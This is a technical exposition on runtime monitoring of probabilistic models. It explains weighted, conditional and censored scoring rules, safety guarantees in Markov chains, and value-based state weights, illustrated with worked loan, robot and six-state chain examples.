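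### Errors that cancel in the average

Some errors don't show up in the average score. Kurečka and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line of cells, trying to go left or right with equal probability. In the model, each attempt succeeds 75% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so attempts to go right succeed 95% of the time and attempts to go left only 55%.

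Over all attempts the success rate is still 75%. The model's average Brier score is 0.375, the same as it would be if the model were right, so an alarm that compares the actual score with the expected one will never detect the wind. A differential monitor with the true chain as its reference would find an excess of 0.08, but the true chain is available only in experiments. In the grid-world tests, which all involved this sort of wind, the Brier-based alarm missed 93% of the runs in which the fully informed monitor raised an alarm.

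A state weight can expose this error. The agent's intended direction is available to the monitor before the move, so the monitor can weight attempts to go left by 1 and attempts to go right by 0. The average score over the attempts to go left is 0.575, well above the 0.375 the model implies.

### Weighting the bank's decisions

The lending example uses weights for the opposite purpose, to remove an error that does not affect the claim. The difference between the grant rates depends only on what happens after an applicant from group A or group B has arrived, so Henzinger and colleagues give these two states a weight of 1 and every other state a weight of 0.

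At each step the weighted monitor adds the state weight α to the weighted time T, and then updates the average:

new average = ((T − α) × old average + α × new score) / T

A step with weight zero changes nothing. (The definition in the published text is correct, but the pseudocode subtracts 1 where this formula subtracts α, which gives the wrong average for any weight other than 1.) The monitor still needs to store only a few numbers if the weights depend only on the current state, but it may have to store the whole past if the weights depend on it.

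Over the four steps in the earlier example, the weighted monitor counts only the refusal and the grant, and both models average 0.58. The long-run figures follow from how often the real chain visits each state. Every applicant produces one step from the start state and one from a group state, and the 64% who receive a loan produce two more.

| State | Share of steps | Excess Brier score of the bank's model | State weight |
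|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.5% | 0.72 | 0 |
| Applicant from group A | 24.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Applicant from group B | 6.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Loan granted | 19.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Loan repaid or in default | 19.5% | 0 | 0 |

The excess at the start state is (0.2 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.72. The plain average excess is 0.305 × 0.72, or about 0.22, and the weighted average excess is exactly zero.

The experiment by Henzinger and colleagues supports this. They used a model with an additional fault, which swapped the probabilities of repayment and default. The average monitor clearly distinguished this model from the true chain, but the weighted monitor did not. The weighted monitor's interval narrowed more slowly, as expected when only three steps in ten count.

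As with the pump's two states, the weighted average still depends on how often each group appears. Group A has four times the influence of group B, although the claim depends equally on both grant rates. If the model put group B's grant rate at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the weighted excess would be 0.016. The same error of 0.2 in group A's rate would give 0.064. A weight of 4 on group B makes the two errors count equally.

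A harder problem is that the score ignores the direction of an error. Suppose the model overstates both grant rates by 0.1. The difference is still 0.3, so the claim is unaffected. Now suppose it overstates group A's rate by 0.1 and understates group B's by 0.1. The model then gives a difference of 0.5, which is far too high. The weighted excess is 0.02 in both cases, and no choice of state weights can distinguish them. A weighted excess of zero confirms the claim, but the claim can still be true when the excess is positive.

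### A different claim about the same bank

The bank's treasurer has another use for the model: estimating what share of all applicants will receive a loan. The true share is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

and the model gives

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

For 10,000 applicants, the treasurer would budget for 4,600 loans, but the bank would grant about 6,400. The weighted monitor would never warn of this, because the error comes entirely from the start state, which has zero weight. If the bank used the model to estimate defaults, the same weights would also hide the second fault in the published experiment. If 90% of borrowers repaid, that model would predict that 90% default.

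Weights depend on the property being monitored, so weights that suit the first claim are wrong for the others, even though the bank and the model are the same. The treasurer should not take reassurance from a monitor that someone set up for a fairness audit.

Giving the start state a weight of 1 as well would reveal the treasurer's problem, since the weighted excess would rise from 0 to 0.36. But this choice also depends on the rest of the chain. The error in the overall grant rate, 0.18, is the error in group A's share (0.6) multiplied by the difference between the two groups' grant rates (0.3). If the bank granted loans to both groups at the same rate, the swapped shares would not affect the treasurer's estimate, but the excess at the start state would still be 0.72. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled method for deriving a monitor from a property.

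### Monitoring the claim without scoring the model

A simpler way to check the fairness claim is to estimate the difference between the grant rates from the bank's decisions, without a model. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues do this with an interval that they update after each decision in less than a millisecond. This works better for the audit than a weighted score because it measures the difference the auditor wants, including its sign. Estimation is harder when part of the state is hidden, such as applicants' credit scores. The method then assumes that the process has already settled into its long-run behaviour, and it needs a known bound on how quickly the process settles. *FairMon* (2026), a tool for the same kind of monitoring, adds conditional probabilities to a monitoring language so that an auditor can write a fairness measure directly.

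Counting outcomes, as a bank can with loans, is less useful when the claim is about something that has not happened yet. An engineer who claims that a robot will almost certainly reach its target cannot wait for thousands of failures. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) instead monitor the argument behind such a claim in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state. If its expected value changes in a prescribed way at each step, typically by falling, a theorem guarantees the claimed property.

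In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target at each step or slips back by the same distance, and the model gives a slip a probability of 25%. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. If the real robot slips only 10% of the time, an alignment monitor would eventually detect that the model is wrong, with an excess Brier score of 0.045. The certificate monitor should not raise an alarm, because the distance falls by 0.008 per step on average, more than the 0.005 the proof requires.

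The certificate can also be stricter than the property. If the robot slips 30% of the time, the distance falls by only 0.004 per step. This breaks the condition and justifies an alarm, but the robot will still reach its target.

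## Weighting the transitions that would break a safety guarantee

In the loan example, the weights depended only on the state in which the bank's model made its forecast. Such weights cannot help when two unexpected moves from the same state have very different consequences. The second example of Henzinger and colleagues, a Markov chain with six states, s1 to s6, contains a state like this. State s4 is unsafe. The model gives a system that starts in s1 a 90% chance of never reaching s4. The true chance is zero, entirely because of one move that the model treats as impossible.

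### Sets of states that a system never leaves

The 90% figure depends on the states s3, s5 and s6. In the model, a system that enters this set never leaves it, and is safe from then on because s4 lies outside the set. Such a set is called a bottom strongly connected component. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a set in which the system can get from any state to any other and has zero probability of moving to a state outside.

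These sets determine the long-run behavior of a finite Markov chain. Katoen (2018) proves in the lecture notes *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that the chain ends up in one of them with probability 1 and then visits every state in that set infinitely often.

The model predicts that s3 always follows s6, but s6 can also lead to s5 or s2. The transition to s5 doesn't break the guarantee, because s5 is already in the set. Omitting this transition makes the model wrong about how the system moves among the three states, but doesn't make the system unsafe.

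The move to s2 leads out of the set, and from s2 the system can go on to s4. The system keeps returning to s6 as long as it stays in the set, so if each visit carries some fixed chance of an exit, however small, an exit eventually happens with probability 1. Katoen gives the general rule that, in a finite chain, whether an event has probability 1 depends only on which moves are possible, not on how probable they are. In an example by Daca and colleagues, adding one move of arbitrarily low probability raises the chance of reaching a target state from 0.5 to 1.

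Because s2 is not itself the unsafe state, a monitor that reacts to the exit from s6 to s2 could raise an alarm before any harm occurs.

### Reweighting the forecast before scoring it

Simply multiplying the score by an outcome weight would reward exaggeration, as it did with heat records. Henzinger and colleagues instead use a construction by Holzmann and Klar, the conditional weighted score. Let q be the forecast and β(x) the weight of the next state x. The first step multiplies each forecast probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to one:

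q_β(x) = β(x)q(x) / Σ_z β(z)q(z)

The second step applies an ordinary proper score S to this reweighted forecast and multiplies the result by the weight of the state that occurred:

S_β(q, x) = β(x) · S(q_β, x)

To see why this is proper, let p be the true distribution and write Z for the sum Σ_x β(x)p(x). The expected score is then

Σ_x p(x)β(x) · S(q_β, x) = Z · Σ_x p_β(x) · S(q_β, x)

The forecaster cannot change Z. The remaining sum is the ordinary expected score of q_β when the outcomes follow p_β, and it is lowest when the two are equal. Announcing the true p makes them equal, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. For the Brier score, the excess over the minimum is Z times the squared distance between p_β and q_β.

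Henzinger and colleagues give an exit from the set an outcome weight of 1 and every other move a weight of 0.05. They also weight states, with α equal to 1 inside the set and 0.1 elsewhere.

### What the weights do at s6

The forecast at s6 gives s3 probability 1 of coming next. Suppose the system actually goes elsewhere on 10% of its visits to s6. Without weights, the excess Brier score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whether the system goes to s5 or to s2 on those visits.

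If it goes to s5, both possible moves have weight 0.05, so reweighting leaves the probabilities unchanged. The excess is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

If it goes to s2, the true distribution's weighted total is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. After rescaling, the exit's true probability is 0.1 / 0.145, or 69%, while its forecast probability is still zero. The excess is 0.145 × 2 × 0.69², or about 0.138.

| Unexpected move, on 10% of visits | Weights | Model's expected score | True chain's expected score | Excess |
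|---|---|---|---|---|
| To s5 (harmless) | none | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| To s2 (exit) | none | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| To s5 (harmless) | 0.05 and 1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| To s2 (exit) | 0.05 and 1 | 0.200 | 0.062 | 0.138 |

The exit now counts 138 times as much as the harmless move. But the model's score for the exit is 0.2 with or without the weights, because the model gets the maximum penalty of 2 on one visit in ten. The weights raise the excess by lowering the score of a perfect forecast. An operator who sees only the model's raw score would notice only that the harmless error had shrunk. To see the larger excess, the operator needs a reference model that allows for exits.

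These weights cover only part of the claim, because the 90% figure also depends on whether the system enters the set, and that is decided in states where the weights are low. If a single two-way step decided it, and the real chance of entering were 50% instead of 90%, the chance of staying safe would fall by the same amount. The ordinary excess for this error is 0.32, but the weighted excess is only 0.016, in a state that has a tenth of s6's influence on the average. The weights can also be too strict, because they penalise every exit equally, including one to a state from which the system could only return to the set.

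### The published run

Henzinger and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted monitors on this chain and show example runs. The weighted monitor distinguished the model from the real system earlier, although its interval narrowed more slowly. They conclude that it is more sensitive to safety-critical errors.

The description of the experiment, however, reverses the roles in the example. The two extra moves belong to the real system in the example but to the model in the experiment. From s6, the model gives s5 and s2 a probability of 10% each and s3 the remaining 80%. Read literally, the experiment tests a model that predicts exits that never happen. This is the less dangerous mistake because the real system is safer than the model implies.

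The direction makes no difference to the unweighted score, which has an excess of 0.06 at s6 in both cases. It does affect the weighted score:

| Error at s6 | Unweighted excess | Weighted excess |
|---|---|---|
| Real system makes both extra moves, model omits them | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Model predicts both extra moves, real system never makes them | 0.06 | 0.050 |

The squared distance between the two reweighted distributions is the same in both rows, but Z is 0.145 when exits occur and 0.05 when they do not. So a missed exit counts nearly three times as much as a predicted exit that never happens, which is useful. With the roles as described in the experiment, though, weighting slightly reduces the excess at s6. The reported advantage of the weighted monitor would be easier to explain with the roles as in the example, so the description may contain a mistake. If the description is accurate,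 the run gives little evidence about the case that motivated the weights.

### Exits that are very rare

The table assumes a model that rules exits out. The guarantee fails completely as soon as an exit is possible, but the excess score shrinks faster than the exit's probability. Without weights, an exit that is ten times rarer gives an excess a hundred times smaller. With the weights, the excess shrinks more slowly than the unweighted excess while exits are common, and almost as fast once they are rare.

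| True chance of an exit per visit to s6 | Unweighted excess | Weighted excess | Visits needed for a 99% chance of seeing an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.138 | 44 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0034 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | 4,603 |

In every row, the system will eventually leave the set. Weighting multiplies the excess by about 7 in the first row and by almost 20 in the last, but the weighted excess in the last row is still tiny.

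A monitor does not need an average to refute a model that calls exits impossible. One observed exit is enough. If no exit has occurred, the number of visits gives some assurance. Suppose that every possible move in the real system has a probability of at least p_min. Daca and colleagues prove that if a given set does have an exit, the chance of visiting each of its states k times without the exit showing up is at most

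(1 − p_min)^k

If every possible move has a probability of at least 1% (p_min), the chance of never seeing a particular move in 500 visits to its starting state is below 0.7%. The bound was developed for simulations, where it lets a program stop a run early once the system has almost certainly entered a set of states that it cannot leave. Applying it to a real machine requires a lower limit on the probability of every possible move. The paper that introduced the bound argues that such limits are often available, for example from known reaction rates in chemistry, but an engineer worried about unknown faults may not have one.

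Scores are more useful when a model gives exits a small positive probability, as learned models often do. A single exit does not refute a forecast of 1%, so the monitor has to determine whether the true probability is closer to 1% or 10%. The conditional score cannot distinguish between the two if it uses the wrong weights.

### The blind spot

If s2 is the only exit and every other move has a weight of zero, as someone who cares only about exits might choose, then a model that assigns an exit a probability of one in a million gets the same score at every step as a model that assigns it 50%. The reweighted forecast gives s2 a probability of 1, whatever probability the model assigned it, so the score is 0 when the system exits. When the system does not exit, the score is 0 because the move that occurred has a weight of zero.

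When a state has several exits, the score measures only errors in their relative proportions. Suppose s6 had a second exit leading straight to s4, and the true probabilities were 8% for s2 and 2% for s4. A model that predicted 0.8% and 0.2% would understate the probability of each exit by a factor of ten and still have an excess of zero.

Holzmann and Klar prove that, if the underlying score is strictly proper, a forecast gets the best expected weighted score exactly when it is proportional to the true distribution on the outcomes with positive weight. The weighted score therefore does not penalize a forecast that multiplies the true probabilities of all those outcomes by the same factor. When every outcome has positive weight, that factor must be 1 because both sets of probabilities add up to one, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score.

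They also assume that the forecast gives some probability to the outcomes that have weight, because otherwise the rescaling divides zero by zero. The safety guarantee in the example comes from a model that gives exits zero probability, so that model's score would be undefined if only exits had weight.

### Keeping small positive weights

Henzinger and colleagues avoid the problem by giving ordinary moves a weight of 0.05. Choosing that number takes some care, because a weight close to zero brings back most of the blind spot. In the table, s2 is the only unexpected move and its true probability is 10%.

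| Weight of ordinary moves (exit = 1) | Excess if the model says 0% | Excess if the model says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.138 | 0.079 |
| 0.01 | 0.183 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.198 | 0.001 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 |

For the model that predicts 1%, lowering the weight makes the score more sensitive to the error at first, then less sensitive. At a weight of 0.001, the score is less sensitive than an unweighted score would be. A weight of 0.05 happens to be close to the best choice for this pair of probabilities. If the predicted and true chances of an exit were both ten times smaller, the best weight would be about ten times smaller too, so an operator would have to know roughly how rare exits are to choose it.

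Forecasters of extreme weather sometimes keep a base weight so that they can use all their data. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) describes weights that combine a constant weight everywhere with extra weight above a threshold. With these weights, the CRPS becomes the sum of the ordinary CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS.

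### Adding a score for the exit itself

The second repair keeps the zero weights and scores the missing information separately. Holzmann and Klar add any strictly proper score for whether an outcome with positive weight occurred. The conditional score then evaluates how the prediction divides probability among the exits, and the added score evaluates the predicted probability of any exit.

If the added part uses the Brier score, a model that predicts a 1% chance of an exit when the true chance is 10% has an excess score of 2 × 0.09², or about 0.016. The model that understates both exits tenfold also has an excess of 0.016, whereas the conditional score alone gave it zero. A forecast of exactly zero still needs a special convention in the conditional part.

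The user must pick the second score in this approach, and that choice affects how much an error in the overall chance of an exit counts relative to an error in how that chance is split among the exits. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) object in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the sum generally does not measure error the way the original score did.

### Merging the outcomes that do not matter

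Their preferred alternative is censoring, which merges all the unimportant outcomes into one. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) introduced it for the logarithmic score in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, motivated by large financial losses. De Punder and colleagues extended it to other strictly proper scores. At s6, the monitor would merge s3 and s5 into a single outcome, "stayed in the set", in both the forecast and the observation, then apply the ordinary Brier score.

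The model's forecast becomes 100% for staying and 0% for s2. If the system moves to s5 on 10% of visits, the merged forecast is correct and the excess is zero. If it moves to s2 on 10% of visits instead, the excess is 0.02. A forecast of zero causes no problem because nothing has to be rescaled.

De Punder and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a game. A container holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and Jim wins a car only if he draws the silver one. Jim guesses that there are one silver, four orange and one blue. Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. They compare the guesses with the logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same picture:

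| Excess Brier score | Jim | Pam |
|---|---|---|
| All colours count | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| Conditional score, weight only on silver | 0 | 0 |
| Orange and blue merged | 0 | 0.056 |

Pam's guess is better overall, but Jim is right about the only probability that affects the prize. Both get the same conditional score, even though Pam's estimate of the chance of winning is twice the true value.

Censoring leaves the excess for the error about the exit at 0.02, the same as without weights, whereas small positive weights magnify it. Censoring helps only by removing harmless errors. It can also handle intermediate weights, by treating an outcome with a weight of 0.05 as if the monitor received it 5% of the time and received only the merged outcome otherwise. With the weights from the safety example, this gives an excess of 0.019 for the exit and 0.00005 for the harmless move.

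The threshold-weighted CRPS, which corrected the evaluation of record heat, is a censored score when it counts only temperatures above a threshold, because it merges all the temperatures below. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) use the same idea in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* to evaluate forecasts of floods and strong winds at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. A flood model with a seven-day horizon cannot predict when a river will flood after that, so they merge all later times into "not within seven days". They show that probabilities and quantiles of the flood time can still be scored soundly this way, but a forecast of the mean flood time cannot, since the mean depends on the exact times after day seven.

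Merging also has a statistical advantage when two fully specified forecasts are compared only on their predictions for the important outcomes. De Punder and colleagues prove that the most powerful test then compares the forecasts' censored logarithmic scores, and that a test based on the conditional version is less powerful. However, the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues cannot use the logarithmic score because that score is unbounded. The censored Brier score is bounded, but the proof does not cover it.

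## Computing weights from the property to be protected

Henzinger and colleagues chose the weights in their safety example by hand instead of deriving them from the safety figure the weights are meant to protect. They suggest that a method for deriving weights might come from conformance testing, which compares the outputs of a system and a model, or from reward scaling, which adjusts a learning program's rewards so that the program meets a specification.

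Another candidate comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers often train these programs inside a model of the world, so they need to know how much the model's errors distort its predictions of total reward. Their answer also works for a property that holds with some probability, such as "the system stays safe for 100 steps".

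### From a forecasting error to an error about the property

Let v_k(s) be the model's probability that a system in state s stays safe for the next k steps. This is the value of the state. It is 0 in a dangerous state and 1 in a safe state with no steps left. In every other case, it is the average value of the next state under the model's own forecast q:

v_k(s) = Σ_x q(x | s) · v_{k−1}(x)

Now follow the real system for n steps and write down the value of each state it reaches, with one step fewer remaining each time. The first number is the model's predicted probability that the property will hold. The last is 1 if the property held and 0 if it failed, so its average over many runs is the true probability. The gap between the prediction and the truth is therefore the sum of the average drops in value along the way. If p is the real distribution over the next state, the average drop at one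 step is

g(s) = Σ_x (q(x | s) − p(x | s)) · v(x)

where v(x) uses the number of steps left after the move. Call g the value error. The whole gap is then

predicted probability − true probability = Σ_t 𝔼[g(s_t)]

where the states s_t are the ones the real system visits.

How much an error matters therefore depends on how often the real system visits the state and how much the possible next states differ in value. If those next states all have the same value, g is zero however wrong the forecast is, because q and p each add up to one.

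The treasurer's problem in the loan example is a short test of the formula. For a claim about the share of applicants who receive a loan, an applicant from group A has a value of 0.7 and one from group B has a value of 0.4. The value error at the start state is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.7 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = −0.18, which is the gap between the model's 46% and the true 64%.

This formula descends from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) while studying how often a program must visit a state before its model of that state is reliable. The lemma is a bound showing that if every transition probability is accurate enough, the model's predicted return is close to the real one. Because it requires the same accuracy everywhere, it can't be used to rank states. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning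 with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) gives the exact version, called a "telescoping lemma", for problems in which later rewards count for less. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves it for a fixed number of steps, which is the form used here.

The formula depends on how the system currently behaves. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) warns that measures of this kind miss an error in a rarely visited state, even though that error could make a course of action bad. If an operator changes the controller and the system starts to visit that state, the old total no longer applies.

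### A leak over 100 steps

Suppose the model predicts that a system in a safe state never leaves it. In reality, it moves from there to danger 1% of the time. The model's value is 1 for the safe state and 0 for danger, so the value error is 0.01 at every step the system is still safe. The chance of still being safe after t steps is 0.99^t, and the gap over 100 steps is

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

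The model gives a 100% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, and the true chance is 37%.

By contrast, another state has two equally safe successors, and the model predicts a 50/50 split between them when the real split is 90/10.

| | Leak to danger | Wrong split |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Real distribution | 99% / 1% | 90% / 10% |
| Excess Brier score per visit | 0.0002 | 0.32 |
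| Value error per visit | 0.01 | 0 |
| Effect on the safety claim | 63 points too high | none |

The harmless error has 1,600 times the excess of the fatal one. If a system spent half its steps in each kind of state, correcting the harmless error would remove 99.9% of the average excess without making the safety figure more accurate.

The number of visits matters as much as the difference in value. If the system passed through the leaky state on only ten of its hundred steps, the same 1% error would make the safety figure about 10 points too high instead of 63.

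Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the leak is as bad as an error of its size can be. They prove that if the forecast misplaces at most a share δ of its probability in every state, the real and predicted distributions over states still have at least (1 − δ)^t of their probability in common after t steps. With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, that is 37%, as in the example. Their worst case is also a state that should lead only to itself but leaks a little each time. Older proofs add up the errors, which here gives 100 × 0.01 = 1 and allows the safety figure to be wrong by any amount.

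Under this bound, an engineer who knows nothing about which states matter can guarantee that a 100-step figure is within one percentage point only if δ is at most about 0.0001. A leak of that size has an excess Brier score of 0.00000002.

### Turning the formula into a state weight

A common next step in the literature discards the information needed to compute a weight. *MoMA* (2024), for example, replaces the values with their largest possible size, which leaves only the average amount of misplaced probability. This is 0.4 per visit for the wrong split and 0.01 for the leak, so the wrong split again looks worse even though it is harmless.

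For the Brier score, a state weight that keeps the information is

α(s) = Σ_x (v(x) − v̄)²

where the sum runs over the possible next states and v̄ is the plain average of their values. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

g(s)² ≤ α(s) × excess Brier score

and the two sides are equal when there are only two possible next states. For the leak, α is 0.5 and the product is 0.0001, the square of 0.01. For the wrong split, α is zero. Applying the same inequality across a run of n steps shows that the error about the property is at most √(n × W), where W is the expected total of the weighted excess over the run. In the 100-step example, W is about 0.0063, so the safety figure could be wrong by at most 80 points. The actual error is 63.

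Using values also makes the penalty for leaving a safe set depend on which state is entered, whereas the hand-picked weights penalise all exits equally. In the six-state chain, the penalty for a move to s2 is 1 minus the value of s2, and the penalty for a move straight to the unsafe state s4 would be 1.

The weights keep the 0.32 from masking a small leak, but they do not make the leak look large. The monitor divides by the weighted time, so a constant weight cancels out, and the average excess in the leaky state is still 0.0002. The size of the threat to the property depends on the total excess over the run.

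Computing the weights also requires a list of the states that could really come next. In the 100-step example, the model lists only one possible next state. A weight computed from that list would compare the state with itself and be zero, even though the model is fatally wrong there. The engineer has to add the dangerous state that the model rules out.

Computing the values is routine for a model of moderate size. *RECREG* (2026), a method for blocking unsafe actions by a learning agent, applies the simulation lemma to the probability that a safety property holds over a fixed number of steps. It computes that probability from the model either exactly, using matrix multiplications whose number is proportional to the number of steps, or by simulation. By its formula, estimating one state's value to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 simulated runs.

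When people rely on a model for several claims, each claim has its own values. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that penalizes each model error by the worst effect it could have on any value function in a chosen class. A monitor could similarly use, in each state, the largest of the claims' weights. The bank's auditor and treasurer could then share one monitor, but it would raise more alarms that concern only one of them.

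### A shortcut that rewards overconfidence

Comparing values directly, instead of using the Brier score, measures the value error, which is what counts, but it can favour the wrong model if the model's expected value is estimated from a single sample. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves this in its study of a family of training losses that includes the one in MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Programs that learn models for planning often compare values directly, and they sometimes use single-sample estimates.

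Suppose the true chance of danger is 10%. The monitor draws one next state from the model's forecast, observes the real one, and squares the difference between their values, which are 1 for safe and 0 for danger. A model that correctly forecasts a 10% chance of danger has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A model that forecasts no chance of danger has an expected loss of 0.10. The shortcut would therefore favour the kind of model that fails in the 100-step example.

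This happens because sampling from the model's forecast adds the forecast's variance to the loss (0.09 for the honest model and 0 for the overconfident one). Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two samples, estimating this variance and subtracting it. The honest model then scores 0.09 and the overconfident one 0.10. A monitor that receives the whole forecast can avoid the problem by computing the exact expected value and comparing it with the value of the observed state.

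Even the corrected loss tests very little of the model. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can correctly predict the expected value of the next step in a random environment. A value error of zero is evidence only for the claim that defines the values, and the model's forecasts may be wrong in almost every other respect.

### Why the signed terms wait for failures

The value error depends on the unknown distribution p, so a monitor has to estimate it from observed transitions. The obvious estimate for a single step is the drop in value, which is the model's value of the current state minus its value of the next one. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds its version of the simulation lemma from terms of this kind, one for each transition. The estimate is correct on average, and unlike a score it has a sign, so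 it separates errors that overstate safety from errors that understate it.

Over a complete run, though, the drops cancel in pairs. Each intermediate value enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and what remains is

sum of the drops = predicted probability − (1 if the property held, 0 if it failed)

A monitor that adds up the signed terms over many runs therefore counts failures and compares their frequency with the prediction. Computing values and watching transitions adds nothing to the final figure. In the 100-step example, every drop is zero until the system enters danger, and then a single drop of 1 occurs at the same time as the accident.

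Warning signs do not help as much as one might expect. Suppose danger can only follow a warning state, and the system leaves the warning state after one step:

| | Model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning per safe step | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 1% | 1% |
| Warnings in 100 steps | about 1 | about 9 |
| Chance of staying safe for 100 steps | 99% | 91% |

Nine warnings in 100 steps are strong evidence against this model. But each warning lowers the value by about 0.01, and each return to safety raises it by about the same amount. If the run ends without an accident, as 91% of runs do, the signed total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. By this measure, a run with nine warnings went slightly better than the model predicted.

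A state weight prevents the cancellation. If the monitor gives the warning state a weight of zero, it counts only steps that start in the safe state, so entries into the warning state add up and returns are left out. After 100 steps, the total is typically about 0.08, close to the true gap of 8 percentage points, and no accident is needed to measure it. The monitor can also average the drops separately for each state and add up the absolute values, in line with a bound in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024). Errors in opposite directions then cannot offset each other, although the total may overstate the gap.

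Leaving out the warning state is harmless only because the model happens to be right that 1% of warnings end in danger. Checking that figure still requires observing accidents, or at least hundreds of warnings. Weights can speed up the detection of errors that appear before the final step, but not of an error in a figure like this one, which appears only as a failure.

### Testing a policy where its decisions matter

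Before a system is in use, an engineer can test it in the important states without waiting for it to reach them. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses differences in value to choose which of a trained agent's decisions to test. The agent's policy assigns an action to every state, and a given model supplies the probability of each next state after each action. The tests are meant to determine whether the policy is safe with a high enough probability from every state, for example at least 95%.

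At the start, the tester knows none of the policy's decisions. For each state, the algorithm computes an optimistic estimate, which assumes the safest possible action wherever the policy is still unknown, and a pessimistic estimate, which assumes the most dangerous. Whatever the remaining decisions turn out to be, the state is safe if the pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold and unsafe if the optimistic estimate is below it.

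The algorithm then ranks the states:

rank(s) = max over actions a and a′ of [e(s, a) − e(s, a′)]

where e(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after taking action a in state s. It asks the policy what it would do in the highest-ranked states, deletes the actions that the policy did not choose, and computes the estimates again. The process stops once the two estimates nearly agree in every state. This must happen eventually, because with every decision known only one possible behavior is left.

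The ranking is built backwards from hazards. A state two moves from a hazard ranks low at first, because the optimistic estimate assumes that the policy will correct a bad action there on the next move. If testing then shows that the policy moves into the hazard instead, the estimate no longer assumes that correction, and the earlier state moves up the ranking.

Pranger and colleagues first tried this in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without slipping into lava. The grid has 196 states, each defined by the agent's position and direction. For one policy, the algorithm classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe after sampling only 33 decisions. Without the ranking, the same procedure had to sample almost every state on average. The ranked version needs fewer samples because once the decisions beside the lava are known to be safe, no decision further away can lead into it.

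A larger test, with 25,517 states, used a drone that must avoid buildings in the wind. The policies for the three weakest wind settings were safe wherever safety was possible. The other two were unsafe in 15 and 775 states from which a better policy could have stayed safe. The ranking cut the time for a complete verdict from about 30 minutes to under 5 in the weakest wind, but only from 67 minutes to 40 in the strongest. Ordinary random testing also found many failures in the strong winds, but a random test that finds no failure doesn't show whether the untested states are safe.

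A skiing video game with about 2.2 million states had too many ranked states to test them all. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar ones and tested a fifth of each group. If any tested state failed, the whole group failed; otherwise it passed. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the formal guarantee no longer holds, since an untested state in a group that passed may be unsafe.

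The guarantee in the first two experiments also assumes that the model of the environment is correct, and an alignment monitor has to check that assumption. The monitor's designer also can't reuse the ranking as state weights, because the ranking compares actions and ignores errors in the transition probabilities. In the 100-step example, the system has no choice of action, so the leaky state would have a rank of zero. A weight for monitoring has to reflect how much the possible next states differ in value. Henzinger and colleagues cite the ranking only as a precedent for weighting states.

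Later work has changed what a tester needs to know in advance. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not need value estimates. It selects solvable test cases that a large share of a varied set of policies fail, so developers can reuse them on new policies. *RECREG* does not assume a known model. It checks safety on a model estimated from data and allows for that model's error, but the size of the allowance comes from a general limit on forecasting error and does not depend on which next states differ in value.

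## What a weighted monitor can guarantee

However an engineer chooses the weights, the monitor sees only one noisy run, so luck alone will move its weighted average away from the true value. Henzinger and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the difference. Write F̂_t for the weighted average of the scores observed in the first t steps, and F_t for the same average with each score replaced by its expected value under the real distribution. The user picks an error probability δ, such as 0.05, and the monitor computes a half-width ε_t at every step. The theorem says that

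P(|F̂_t − F_t| < ε_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds if the scores and weights have known limits and the user fixes each weight before seeing the outcome it applies to. The system can otherwise do anything, including change over time. The proof builds on *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), which even allows an adversary to choose the next distribution after seeing the forecast.

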